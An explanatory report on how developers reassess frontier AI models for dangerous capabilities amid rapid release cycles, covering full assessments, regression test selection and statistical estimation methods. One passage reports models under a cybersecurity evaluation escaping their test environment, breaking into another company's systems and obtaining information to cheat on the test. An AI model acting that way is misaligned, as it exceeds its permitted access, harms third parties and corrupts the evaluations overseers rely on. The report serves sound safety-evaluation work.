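# Reassessing frontier AI models when updates ship every few weeks

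## What a full assessment involves and why it is not repeated for every update

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some of their abilities could help people do harm on a very large scale, so developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. The main worries are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A full assessment is a complete evaluation of these dangerous capabilities, with testing by experts and strong efforts to draw out what the model can do, and it can take weeks. Leading developers now release new versions in about that time or less. For many of these versions, they rely on a lightweight evaluation, a cheap and mostly automated test that replaces part of the full assessment.

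Developers publish safety policies that explain when and how they will test their models. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the policies specified levels of dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires large frontier developers to publish such a policy and follow it.

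### The steps of a full assessment

Companies assess their models differently, but *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) outlines what their practices have in common. It is a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

A full assessment starts with a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of person could use an AI system to cause severe harm and what currently stands in their way. Developers usually write it with specialists in the field. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers how far each actor is from being able to cause that harm. A novice, a criminal group and a state laboratory start with different skills, money and materials, so evaluators need to know which of the missing pieces the model supplies.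 For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well, but its user would still need centrifuges.

The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's policy, as *Common Elements* quoted it in 2025, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's nearest equivalent counted only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. These thresholds describe what someone could do with the model, and no test score corresponds to them exactly. Developers therefore also use indicative thresholds, which are scores on automated tests, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold.

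The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its full ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test about them even if it could answer correctly. Testers therefore use versions of the model that seldom refuse, sometimes giving them extra training on the dangerous subject. They also vary the prompts, add software tools and allow more computing time per answer. How much effort they make depends on what a realistic attacker could manage. The Forum also advises leaving a margin, because outsiders often find better elicitation techniques in the months after a release.

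Automated tests come early because they are cheap. They include question sets in biology, programming tasks, and "capture the flag" exercises in which the model must break into a practice system. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, the assessment may stop there. If the model is closer to a threshold, human experts test it too. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get the model to help with misuse. They focus on bottlenecks, the skills that real attackers are held back by lacking, such as hands-on laboratory technique.

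Human uplift studies take even longer. Researchers give one group of people access to the model and another group only conventional resources, set both the same task, and measure the difference. CSIS cites two results that show why a quiz cannot replace this step. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants attempted multistage work in a laboratory, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many finished. The tasks differed, so the results do not contradict each other, but a developer who had only the first result would probably overestimate the danger. The laboratory result does not rule out a modest effect, which a trial of that size can miss.

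Developers also bring in outside evaluators, either private testing groups or public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work in autumn 2026, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Governments sometimes insist on assessing a model themselves. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July.

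The last step is to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict access, or test further. Some developers separate the people who run the tests from those who decide, so that the testers are not directly under pressure to meet a launch date. According to the Forum, the decision-makers need the authority to stop a release, and they take formal responsibility for any remaining risk.

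### What the slow parts cost

The Forum estimates that a comparison based on automated benchmarks takes days, and that deeper testing of a model near a threshold takes between a few days and a couple of weeks after testers receive the candidate, or longer if they find something. Simulations of a whole attack, of which uplift studies are the main example, take so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions a testing period of 20 business days.

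These durations exclude preparation. Someone has to design a laboratory trial, recruit 153 people for it and supervise them, and faster computers do little to speed up that work.

The Forum also recommends assessing the version that will ship, or one very close to it. Some developers have tried assessing an earlier snapshot and then using automated measurements to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds, but the Forum judged in 2025 that these techniques were not yet reliable. After GPT-6.2 launched in November 2026, OpenAI believed that some early reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. Those were product reviewers, not safety testers, but a two-week safety assessment that begins on an early candidate can also miss late changes.

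### The release rate in late 2026

Google released four models in the seven weeks up to 18 November 2026, by the count in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from an independent firm that benchmarks AI models. Releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that autumn included the following:

- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day of Franzen's report *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came out in the last days of September, then GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.
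- Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and opened it to everyone on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon came next, followed by Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.
- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in late September, within days of GPT-6.1 Sol, as Schenck (2026) noted in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. On 9 November it upgraded its two most powerful models from version 5.1 to 5.2, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

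Hydrogen and Neon are six days apart. A developer could start assessing the next model before it has finished with the last, but it would need several expert teams. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) instead proposes a legal minimum of 10 days of testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a company may use a new model even internally. A 90-day wait from the release of GPT-6 Astra would have lasted until 2 December, and OpenAI had already replaced that model with GPT-6.2 by then.

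The better argument against repeating everything is that many updates are small. Neon scored one point above Carbon on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and its main attractions were lower cost and higher speed. Few people would want a new laboratory trial for that. But a combined score can hide a larger change in one area. On a visual-reasoning test called GDP.pdf, Neon scored 33.4 percent at its "high" effort setting, compared with Carbon's 28.4 percent. At its top setting Neon scored 28.0 percent, so an evaluator who tried only that setting would have recorded no improvement. The Forum similarly warns that two models can look alike on general tests even when the newer one has improved in the narrow field that matters for risk.

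### Kinds of update

Outsiders can tell little from a version number about what the developer changed. An incremental update, which the developer treats as a modest change from an earlier model, can be made in several ways.

The most thorough kind of update is new pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. It produces a new model whose abilities may differ from the old one's in any area. Further post-training continues to train the existing model, using worked examples or rewards for good answers. It costs much less than pretraining but can still add real skill in areas such as programming. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, often to make a cheap variant. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability with little computation of its own, so its training compute is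 a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

A developer can give a model new tools, such as web search, the ability to run code, or control of a computer's screen and keyboard, without changing the model itself. The Forum points out that a model can fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools that appear later. But it does not want every new feature to trigger an assessment. Basic computer use or a longer memory for text may need no extra testing if it doesn't help an attacker. Safeguards can also change separately from the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

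Any of these changes can affect a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do), which CSIS treats separately. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous even though it behaves as designed, while a model that breaks rules may be too weak to do much damage. Both problems can occur at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models had the capability to break in and the propensity to do so without instruction.

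Most safety policies define their thresholds by capability. The EU code also requires risk tiers based on capabilities and lets developers add propensities. Further post-training could make a model more likely to deceive its users without changing any of its capability scores, and tests of capability alone would not detect the change.

### Cheap tests and the errors they make

Software engineers have long rerun a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, after each change to see whether something has got worse. AI developers also use such suites to look for signs that a model has become more dangerous. OpenAI, for example, runs automated tests for each release and deeper reviews for only some.

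To interpret an update's score, testers need an earlier model to compare it with. They can use a fixed baseline, which is the last model that had a full assessment, or a moving baseline, which is the version just before the update. Suppose a rise of more than five points calls for a full assessment and each update adds two points. Under a fixed baseline, the third update is six points up and triggers a full assessment. Under a moving baseline, every update shows a rise of only two points, so after ten updates the model scores 20 points above the last fully assessed version without having triggered another assessment. annawang's proposal uses something close to a fixed baseline, since it compares new models with the last one to complete its waiting period.

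The five-point rule in that example is a trigger, a condition that requires a new assessment. Elapsed time and added computing power can also serve as triggers. Another approach is staged release, in which the developer gives an update to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Google did this with Argon, giving it to a limited set of testers 13 days before everyone else. By the Forum's reasoning, being able to reverse a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

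A quick test can miss a real change or show one that didn't happen. It may miss a change because the model refused to answer, the questions were too easy to separate strong models, or the test didn't cover the area where the new ability lay. Chance can also hide a change. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about five points, or somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same questions. A true gain of three points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance.

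The opposite error is a false alarm, when the test flags a harmless update. False alarms are more likely in large suites. If a suite has ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Making the tests harder to trigger reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Forum considers a miss worse, and accepts that developers may select more models than necessary for further testing, particularly near a threshold, where a small benchmark gain can matter a lot. A company with two releases a year can manage the extra work. At the pace of autumn 2026, unnecessary full assessments would be frequent, because a suite with this false-alarm rate would flag two in every five harmless updates.

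## Choosing which tests to rerun: practice at Google and Facebook

Software companies faced the problem of frequent updates long before AI developers did. Large programs can have millions of tests, and rerunning all of them after every edit takes too much time and computing power. Engineers therefore try to rerun only the tests that an edit could affect, a practice called regression test selection. At Facebook, it halved the cost of testing and let very few faults through. A similar saving would help AI developers, but the method relies on features of ordinary code that language models mostly lack.

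### Safe selection

The strictest form of test selection comes with a proof that it keeps every existing test that could reveal a fault in the modified program. Rothermel and Harrold (1997) called this property safety in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*. Their method compares the text of the two versions. It represents each version as a graph, with a point for each statement and an arrow to each statement that can run next, and records which arrows each test follows in the old version. It then traces the two graphs side by side from the start. Wherever the next statement differs, it selects all the tests that took that arrow.

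They illustrate this with a short procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, an invalid entry, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the part that handles errors and accidentally deletes a statement from the loop that reads the numbers. The method selects the invalid-entry test and the three-number test but skips the empty-file test, because it reaches neither edit.

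The method is safe if it selects every existing test that would reveal a fault in the new version. A test whose path through the program includes no new, changed or deleted statements runs exactly the same statements as before, so under the same conditions it gives the same output. That output was correct, so the test cannot reveal a fault. Any test that does reveal a fault must therefore reach a new, changed or deleted statement, and the tracing selects all the tests that do. The method may also select tests that reveal nothing, since no procedure can identify exactly the fault-revealing tests for every program.

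The proof needs three assumptions. Testers must run the new version under the same conditions as the old one, so that only the code differs. The old version must have passed every test. And the tests must still be valid, so testers must remove any whose expected result no longer matches what the program should do. Even then, the guarantee covers only existing tests. If an edit introduces a fault that none of them would reveal, running the whole suite won't find it either. Rothermel and Harrold treat writing new tests as a separate task.

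Recording every statement that every test runs is expensive, so large companies usually track dependencies between files or groups of files. Suppose an accounting program has three files. The file "dates" does calendar calculations, "invoices" uses "dates", and "login" uses neither. Five tests check the program:

| Test | What it checks | Files it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length of a month | dates |
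| 2 | The late fee on an invoice | invoices, dates |
| 3 | The total of an invoice | invoices, dates |
| 4 | Login with the right password | login |
| 5 | Login with the wrong password | login |

After an edit to "dates", the system follows the dependencies backwards, selects tests 1, 2 and 3, and skips tests 4 and 5. Test 3 is unnecessary because adding up an invoice involves no dates, but a graph of whole files cannot show that. An edit to "invoices" would select only tests 2 and 3.

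The selection is safe only if the graph is complete. Suppose that "login" checks whether a password has expired, using a setting that "dates" writes while the program runs, and that nobody recorded this link. An edit to "dates" could then break test 4, but the system would skip that test.

### Google's dependency graph

*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) describes how Google selected tests for a codebase of two billion lines. Programmers submitted one change per second on average, and the test system did 150 million test runs a day. Google had once tried to test each change separately, but the numbers of changes and tests were both growing, and the computing required grew with the two numbers multiplied together.

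Google therefore tested changes in batches, about every 45 minutes at busy times. For each batch, the system found every test that depended, directly or indirectly, on a file changed since the previous batch, and ran it once. A batch could contain 4.2 million tests, and the researchers saw delays of up to nine hours. Batching also made the cause of a failure harder to find, because if a test passed in one batch and failed in the next, any change in between that affected the test could be responsible.

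Over one month in 2016, changes affected about 5.56 million tests, of which 91 percent passed at least once and never failed. Excluding flaky tests, whose results varied even when the code had not changed, only 1.23 percent of the tests went from pass to fail or back.

Memon and colleagues counted the steps in the dependency graph between each test and the nearest changed file. Almost all the tests that caught a breakage were within ten steps, though other affected tests were as many as 40 steps away. In a simulation, skipping every test more than ten steps away saved 42 percent of the computing resources and missed no breakage. This shortcut doesn't guarantee that every breakage will be caught, because a test eleven steps away could still fail. The simulation also appears to have used the same records that suggested the cut-off, so a trial on later changes would be better evidence.

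Google still separates quick testing from thorough testing. According to *What Breaks Google*, the company runs some tests before a programmer submits a change and more comprehensive ones in batches afterwards.

### Facebook's learned predictor

Facebook's *Predictive test selection* (2018) describes a system that deliberately gives up the guarantee. Many of the company's products shared a few basic libraries, so an edit to one library could affect tests almost everywhere. For an average change to its mobile code, the dependency graph selected as many as a quarter of all tests, most of which were unlikely to find anything.

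Facebook kept the graph as a first filter and trained a model on a large record of past code changes and test results to estimate how likely each remaining test was to fail. Because a new change never matches an old one exactly, the model compared general features of changes and tests. It was a set of decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) describes a later system based on the same idea, whose features include how often a file has changed in various periods.

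The engineers then used recent changes to decide how many tests to run. They required the system to catch over 95 percent of individual test failures, and at least one failing test for over 99.9 percent of faulty changes. The system met both targets while running a third of the tests that the graph selected, at half the previous infrastructure cost.

The two percentages differ because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and the programmer needs to see only one of them fail. If the system caught each failure with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, it would miss 5 percent of the changes that break one test but only about 0.01 percent (0.05³) of those that break three. Real failures are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

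Flaky tests were a problem for the predictor too, since it could learn to predict random failures instead of real faults. Facebook therefore reran failed tests many times when collecting training data, and it retrained the model regularly as the code changed. Most importantly, every change still went through exhaustive testing before it reached users. A fault that the predictor missed would mainly waste other engineers' time, and many software companies limit the damage further with staged releases.

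### The same conditions in a language model

Facebook could rely on known dependencies, clear test results, a long record of failures, and a later run of the full test suite. An AI developer choosing which safety tests to repeat can rely on these much less.

No dependency graph links training data to a model's behaviour. Further training adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for all its answers, so under the safe rule every test must be rerun. In experiments on narrow fine-tuning, training on one small task changed a model's behaviour on unrelated ones, so a developer who reran only the chemistry tests after training on chemistry could miss changes elsewhere.

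One alternative is to run a few tests on the new version and use the results to choose the rest. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI systems that repair software. It grouped tests on which the old version had behaved similarly, then ran a few from each group on the new version. Changes in how the system worked, such as moving back and forth between steps without finishing, helped predict which groups had got worse. The resulting ranking of the groups was consistently better than a random order. But the method depends on the sampled tests resembling the rest of their group, and a new dangerous ability might appear in only one or two tests.

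The software around a model does have dependencies that engineers can trace. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) recorded AI agents' failures and replayed the model's old responses while running new versions of the surrounding code. For all six failures they tried, their tests failed on faulty code and passed on harmless changes. This method could help when an update changes only a tool or a filter, but it cannot test a new model because the replayed responses come from the old one.

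Tests of language models also rarely give clear results. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) gave three reasons why ordinary regression testing does not carry over to these models: correctness is harder to define, small changes in a prompt's wording matter, and the same prompt can produce different answers, which in effect makes every test flaky. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore counts a regression only when performance falls by a statistically significant amount, not when a single test fails.

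In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much a single run can mislead. They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points. Comparing each pair of models on three benchmarks, they found 457 reliable changes, 202 of them declines. They then picked one answer per model at random for each question. These single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 declines, and did so in another 88 cases where there was no reliable decline. In an earlier study of smaller open models, *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that single answers missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed.

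Repeating every question 50 times is practical for short questions but not for long tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports that a 519-question test of a data-analysis agent at Meta takes about three hours. Fifty runs in a row would take more than six days.

Results also depend on the grading. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict rules, but only 0.04 points below when the grader ignored small differences in format. Safety scores depend on how often a model refuses and how the test grades refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which gave refusals the lowest harm rating, found that updated GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that refuses less can score higher even if it knows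 no more than its predecessor.

Facebook's predictor also needed many past failures, and dangerous failures are rare in AI. More examples of ordinary failures might not help much. *Predictive Test Optimization* points out that the frequency of past failures cannot identify a test that fails for the first time. In tests of dangerous capabilities, what matters is often a model's first success at a task that every earlier model failed. A predictor trained on past results would have no basis for predicting that success, and might skip the hardest tests to save money.

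She and Lin's results from the Meta agent support this concern. One of their methods reused a question's old result if it had been nearly constant over the previous week, and ran the remaining questions. When it ran about 69 percent of the questions, its estimate of the overall score was off by 1.54 percentage points on average, compared with 0.93 points for running a random 67 percent. Reusing a result assumes that nothing has changed, so the method misses any change on the questions it skips. It did better at ranking versions of the agent than at estimating their scores.

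Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which of a model's correct answers would become wrong after an update. They studied six updates to open models and found no signal that worked best across all tasks and updates. Many of the signals require running the new model, so a developer cannot use them to decide which tests to skip. The old model's confidence is available beforehand, and for the five updates within a similar range of ability, it was a fairly good guide on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In pairs of one answer that became wrong and one that stayed right, the old model had been less confident in the first 74 to 84 percent of the time. On a programming test the range was 44 to 64 percent, where 50 percent is chance. The programming test was small, with only 10 to 17 answers becoming wrong per update,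 but its results give little reason to rely on confidence for selecting tests of complex skills.

The full run is the condition AI developers could most easily meet, at least for automated tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen regression suite, drawn from important uses and earlier failures, whenever the model or its prompts change. This avoids guessing which tests matter, but it is not equivalent to Facebook's exhaustive run. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent is a full assessment, and if the developer never does one for a given version, no later check will catch what the suite missed.

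### Losses inside a higher average

Even when a developer reruns the whole suite, an average score can hide what changed. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. Because answers to the same question can vary, Xu and Wu looked for lasting changes in each question's success rate. In the table, "better" and "worse" are the shares of questions whose success rates reliably rose or fell.

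| Benchmark | Update | Change in average (points) | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 to Sol | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | GPT-5.4 to Sol | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 to Sol | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 to Sol | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
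| | GPT-5.5 to Sol | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 to Sol | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on all three averages, yet it became reliably worse on 5 to 8.3 percent of the questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between models 1,000 times, their method almost never found a reliable change. The shares would probably be lower on a typical set of questions, since they chose benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models.

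Cacioli found a similar mixture in two smaller models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 questions, with no reliable change on most of them. But more than half were questions the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. Among the rest, Llama 3.1 did better on 34 percent and worse on 28 percent. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law after an update.

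For dangerous capabilities, improvements are a greater concern than declines, and a model can improve on some questions even as its average score falls. Sol scored 4.1 points below GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was reliably better on 9 percent of the questions. The Frontier Model Forum allows an assessment to stop early if a model scores consistently below a safe predecessor, but a developer who looked only at the average could miss a few new dangerous skills. The 9 percent comes from ordinary benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in safety tests.

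The table also shows that a developer cannot work out the total change by adding up reports on each update. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23 percent of the questions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and on 24 percent from GPT-5.5 to Sol. They differed reliably on only 15 percent between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because some changes cancelled out. On following instructions, comparing GPT-5.4 directly with Sol showed more change than either update alone. A developer using a fixed baseline therefore needs question-by-question results from the last fully assessed model, with enough repeated answers to compare them directly with the new model's.

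## Estimating a large test from a small one

Repeating a large suite for every update is expensive even when the tests are automatic. According to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), running one model through HELM, a broad collection of language tests, takes over 4,000 hours on graphics processors or costs over $10,000 in fees. *tinyBenchmarks* instead tests a new model on a few well-chosen questions and uses earlier models' answers to estimate its score on the rest. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, 100 questions were enough to estimate the full score to within about two percentage points on average.

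The average score on 100 random questions has a standard error of up to five percentage points. tinyBenchmarks is more accurate because it also uses what earlier models got right and wrong. It therefore works best when the new model resembles those models, and may work less well for an update that adds a new ability.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The method comes from educational testing. Examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different versions of an exam, and to work out which questions separate strong students from weak ones. tinyBenchmarks treats language models as the students. In the simplest version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

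P = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability, and α is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The parameter β sets the question's difficulty, so a model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals β/α.

Suppose two questions both have difficulty 1, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has 0.5. A model of ability 0 gets the first question right 12 percent of the time, and a model of ability 2 gets it right 88 percent of the time. On the second question, the figures are 38 and 62 percent. An answer to the first question is therefore much better evidence of which model is stronger.

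A single ability is too crude for models that are good at law and bad at physics, so tinyBenchmarks gives each model several. θ and α become lists of numbers, and αθ becomes the sum of the products of their matching entries. The researchers tried lists of 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the length that predicted best. They estimated all these numbers from the right and wrong answers of models on a public leaderboard. They fitted the method to three quarters of the leaderboard's 395 models and tested it on the rest.

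### Choosing and weighting the questions

To pick 100 questions, tinyBenchmarks sorts the whole benchmark into 100 groups of questions with similar difficulty and discrimination, and takes the question nearest the centre of each group. Each chosen question counts in proportion to the size of its group. If a group contains 280 of the 14,000 questions, the question chosen from it contributes 2 percent of the score.

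Maia Polo and colleagues also tried grouping questions directly by which models had answered them correctly. This worked less well on 40 models specialised in fields such as programming, biology and finance, whose strengths differed from those of the general models. The item response version lost only a little accuracy on these models.

One estimate of the full score is the weighted average of the 100 answers. Another comes from the item response model, which finds the abilities that best explain the new model's 100 answers, then calculates the chance of a correct answer on each of the other 13,900 questions. Actual answers make up only 0.7 percent of this second estimate, and the rest is predicted.

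The final method blends the weighted average with the item response predictions. The weighted average gets a weight of b² / (b² + v), where b is the typical error of the predictions and v is the variance of the weighted average. For example, if the predictions are usually off by 3 points and the weighted average has a standard error of 2.5 points, the weight is 9 / (9 + 6.25), or about 59 percent. But b comes from a trial on earlier models. If the new model is unlike them, b will be too small and the blend will rely too much on the predictions.

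In a test on 99 other models, the error on MMLU stayed within four points for all but one very weak model. The method also worked well when the researchers fitted it to older models and tested it on the most recent ones. But they warned that errors could be larger if capability rose rapidly or if a model failed easy questions while answering hard ones. They recommended periodically updating the chosen questions with results from newer models, so someone must still run the full benchmark on some of those models.

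### Models stronger than the earlier ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this weakness by comparing 11 estimation methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. In the main experiments, every method could use only 50 answers from a new model.

They divided the models into earlier and new ones in two ways. In the first, they picked three quarters at random as the earlier models and treated the rest as new, so the two groups were alike. In the second, they used the weakest half as the earlier models and the strongest 30 percent as the new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods, with 50 questions and with 200.

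| Method | Similar models, 50 | Similar models, 200 | Stronger models, 50 | Stronger models, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks' blend | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression was the most accurate method on 50 questions with similar models, but with stronger models its error was nearly three times that of a random sample, and quadrupling the number of questions barely helped. tinyBenchmarks' blend lost much less accuracy with stronger models, but it was no longer more accurate than the random sample. Its good results on recent models are consistent with this, since the newest models on a public leaderboard are not necessarily the strongest.

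The regression fails because it uses differences between earlier models to estimate how well each question predicts the total score. If all of those models failed a question, their results on it don't differ, so the question gets a weight of zero. A new model could then answer it correctly without changing the estimate.

Grouping questions by the raw record of answers has a related problem. Suppose every earlier model failed the same 500 of the 14,000 questions. Those questions have identical records, so they fall into one group, represented by a single question. If a new model can solve half of them, its estimated score will rise by either 3.6 points or nothing, depending on whether it gets that one question right. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities most want to ask the questions that all earlier models failed.

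Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the random sample on average. It uses earlier models' answers to predict the new model's result on every question, then adjusts the random sample's score for how easy or hard the sample was. Suppose the new model gets 60 percent of the 50 sampled questions right, and the predictions average 62 percent for those questions but 58 percent for the rest of a large benchmark. The sample was apparently four points too easy, so the estimate is 56 percent. If the predictions are uninformative, the correction tends to be small and the estimate stays close to the random sample's score.

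AIPW beat the random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but it cut the average error by only about 13 percent. With 200 questions, the reduction was 2 percent. A developer may gain more accuracy by asking more questions, because 100 random questions gave estimates as accurate, on average, as tinyBenchmarks' 50, even for similar models.

These errors are large enough to affect a safety decision. If a developer sets an indicative threshold at 60 percent and estimates a new model's score at 57 percent, with a typical error of 4.7 points, it cannot conclude that the model is below the threshold. A small update probably resembles its predecessor closely enough for the better methods to work, but the developer would have to know the update was small before relying on them.

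Work from 2026 has made the methods more efficient, but they still depend on the answers of earlier models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions that each helped predict the total score without duplicating one another. They also included pairs of questions in the regression, since answering two particular questions correctly may indicate more than the sum of the two. With full results from 30 earlier models and only 5 percent of each benchmark's questions, their method had smaller errors than competing methods and ranked the models more accurately. But a question that all 30 earlier models failed doesn't help rank them, so this method has no basis for choosing it either. Stronger models could therefore expose the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in the older methods.

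Other researchers have tried to avoid running whole tests. The BenchPress system in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and uses disagreement between its predictors as one sign that a prediction may be unreliable. A developer could use that sign to decide which tests to run in full. The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require every earlier model to have answered the same questions, which would suit a developer with incomplete records. The paper tries it with as few as one to eight questions per task. The method still relies on earlier models' answers, so it will probably still have trouble with a new model that has an unfamiliar ability.

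### How many questions a comparison needs

A developer often needs to know only whether an update scores higher than its reference model. It can then ask both versions the same n questions and count each question as +1 if only the new version got it right, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if they had the same result. If the result changes on a share f of the questions and the overall change in score is small, the standard error of the difference in scores is about √(f/n).

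If 10 percent of answers flip between versions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 2.2 points with 200 questions (√(0.10/200)) and 1.0 point with 1,000. If each version were tested on a different set of 200 questions, the standard error could be as much as five points, because one set might be harder than the other.

The number of questions needed to detect a rise of size d is roughly

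n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80 percent power). For a 3-point rise with 10 percent of answers flipping, n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870 questions. At the same flip rate, a 5-point rise needs about 310 questions and a 1-point rise about 7,800. A developer that tests only for rises needs about 690 questions instead of 870 to detect a 3-point rise.

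With 200 questions, the chance of detecting the 3-point rise is about 27 percent, and with 100 it is about 16 percent. Many suites of long tasks have too few tasks to detect such a small rise reliably. The 519-question test of Meta's data-analysis agent, for instance, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise only if it were about four points or more.

The share of answers that flip matters as much as the number of questions. If 20 percent flip, detecting the 3-point rise takes about 1,740 questions. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces the flips due to chance. The formula also assumes the questions are independent, and ten questions about the same chemical reaction provide less evidence than ten about different reactions.

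Estimates from tinyBenchmarks have these limits too. If each version's estimated score is off by two points on average and the errors are unrelated, the estimated difference between the versions will be off by about 2.8 points, almost as much as the rise the developer is looking for. The errors probably cancel in part when the two versions are similar, but they are less likely to cancel when the new version has changed in an unusual way.

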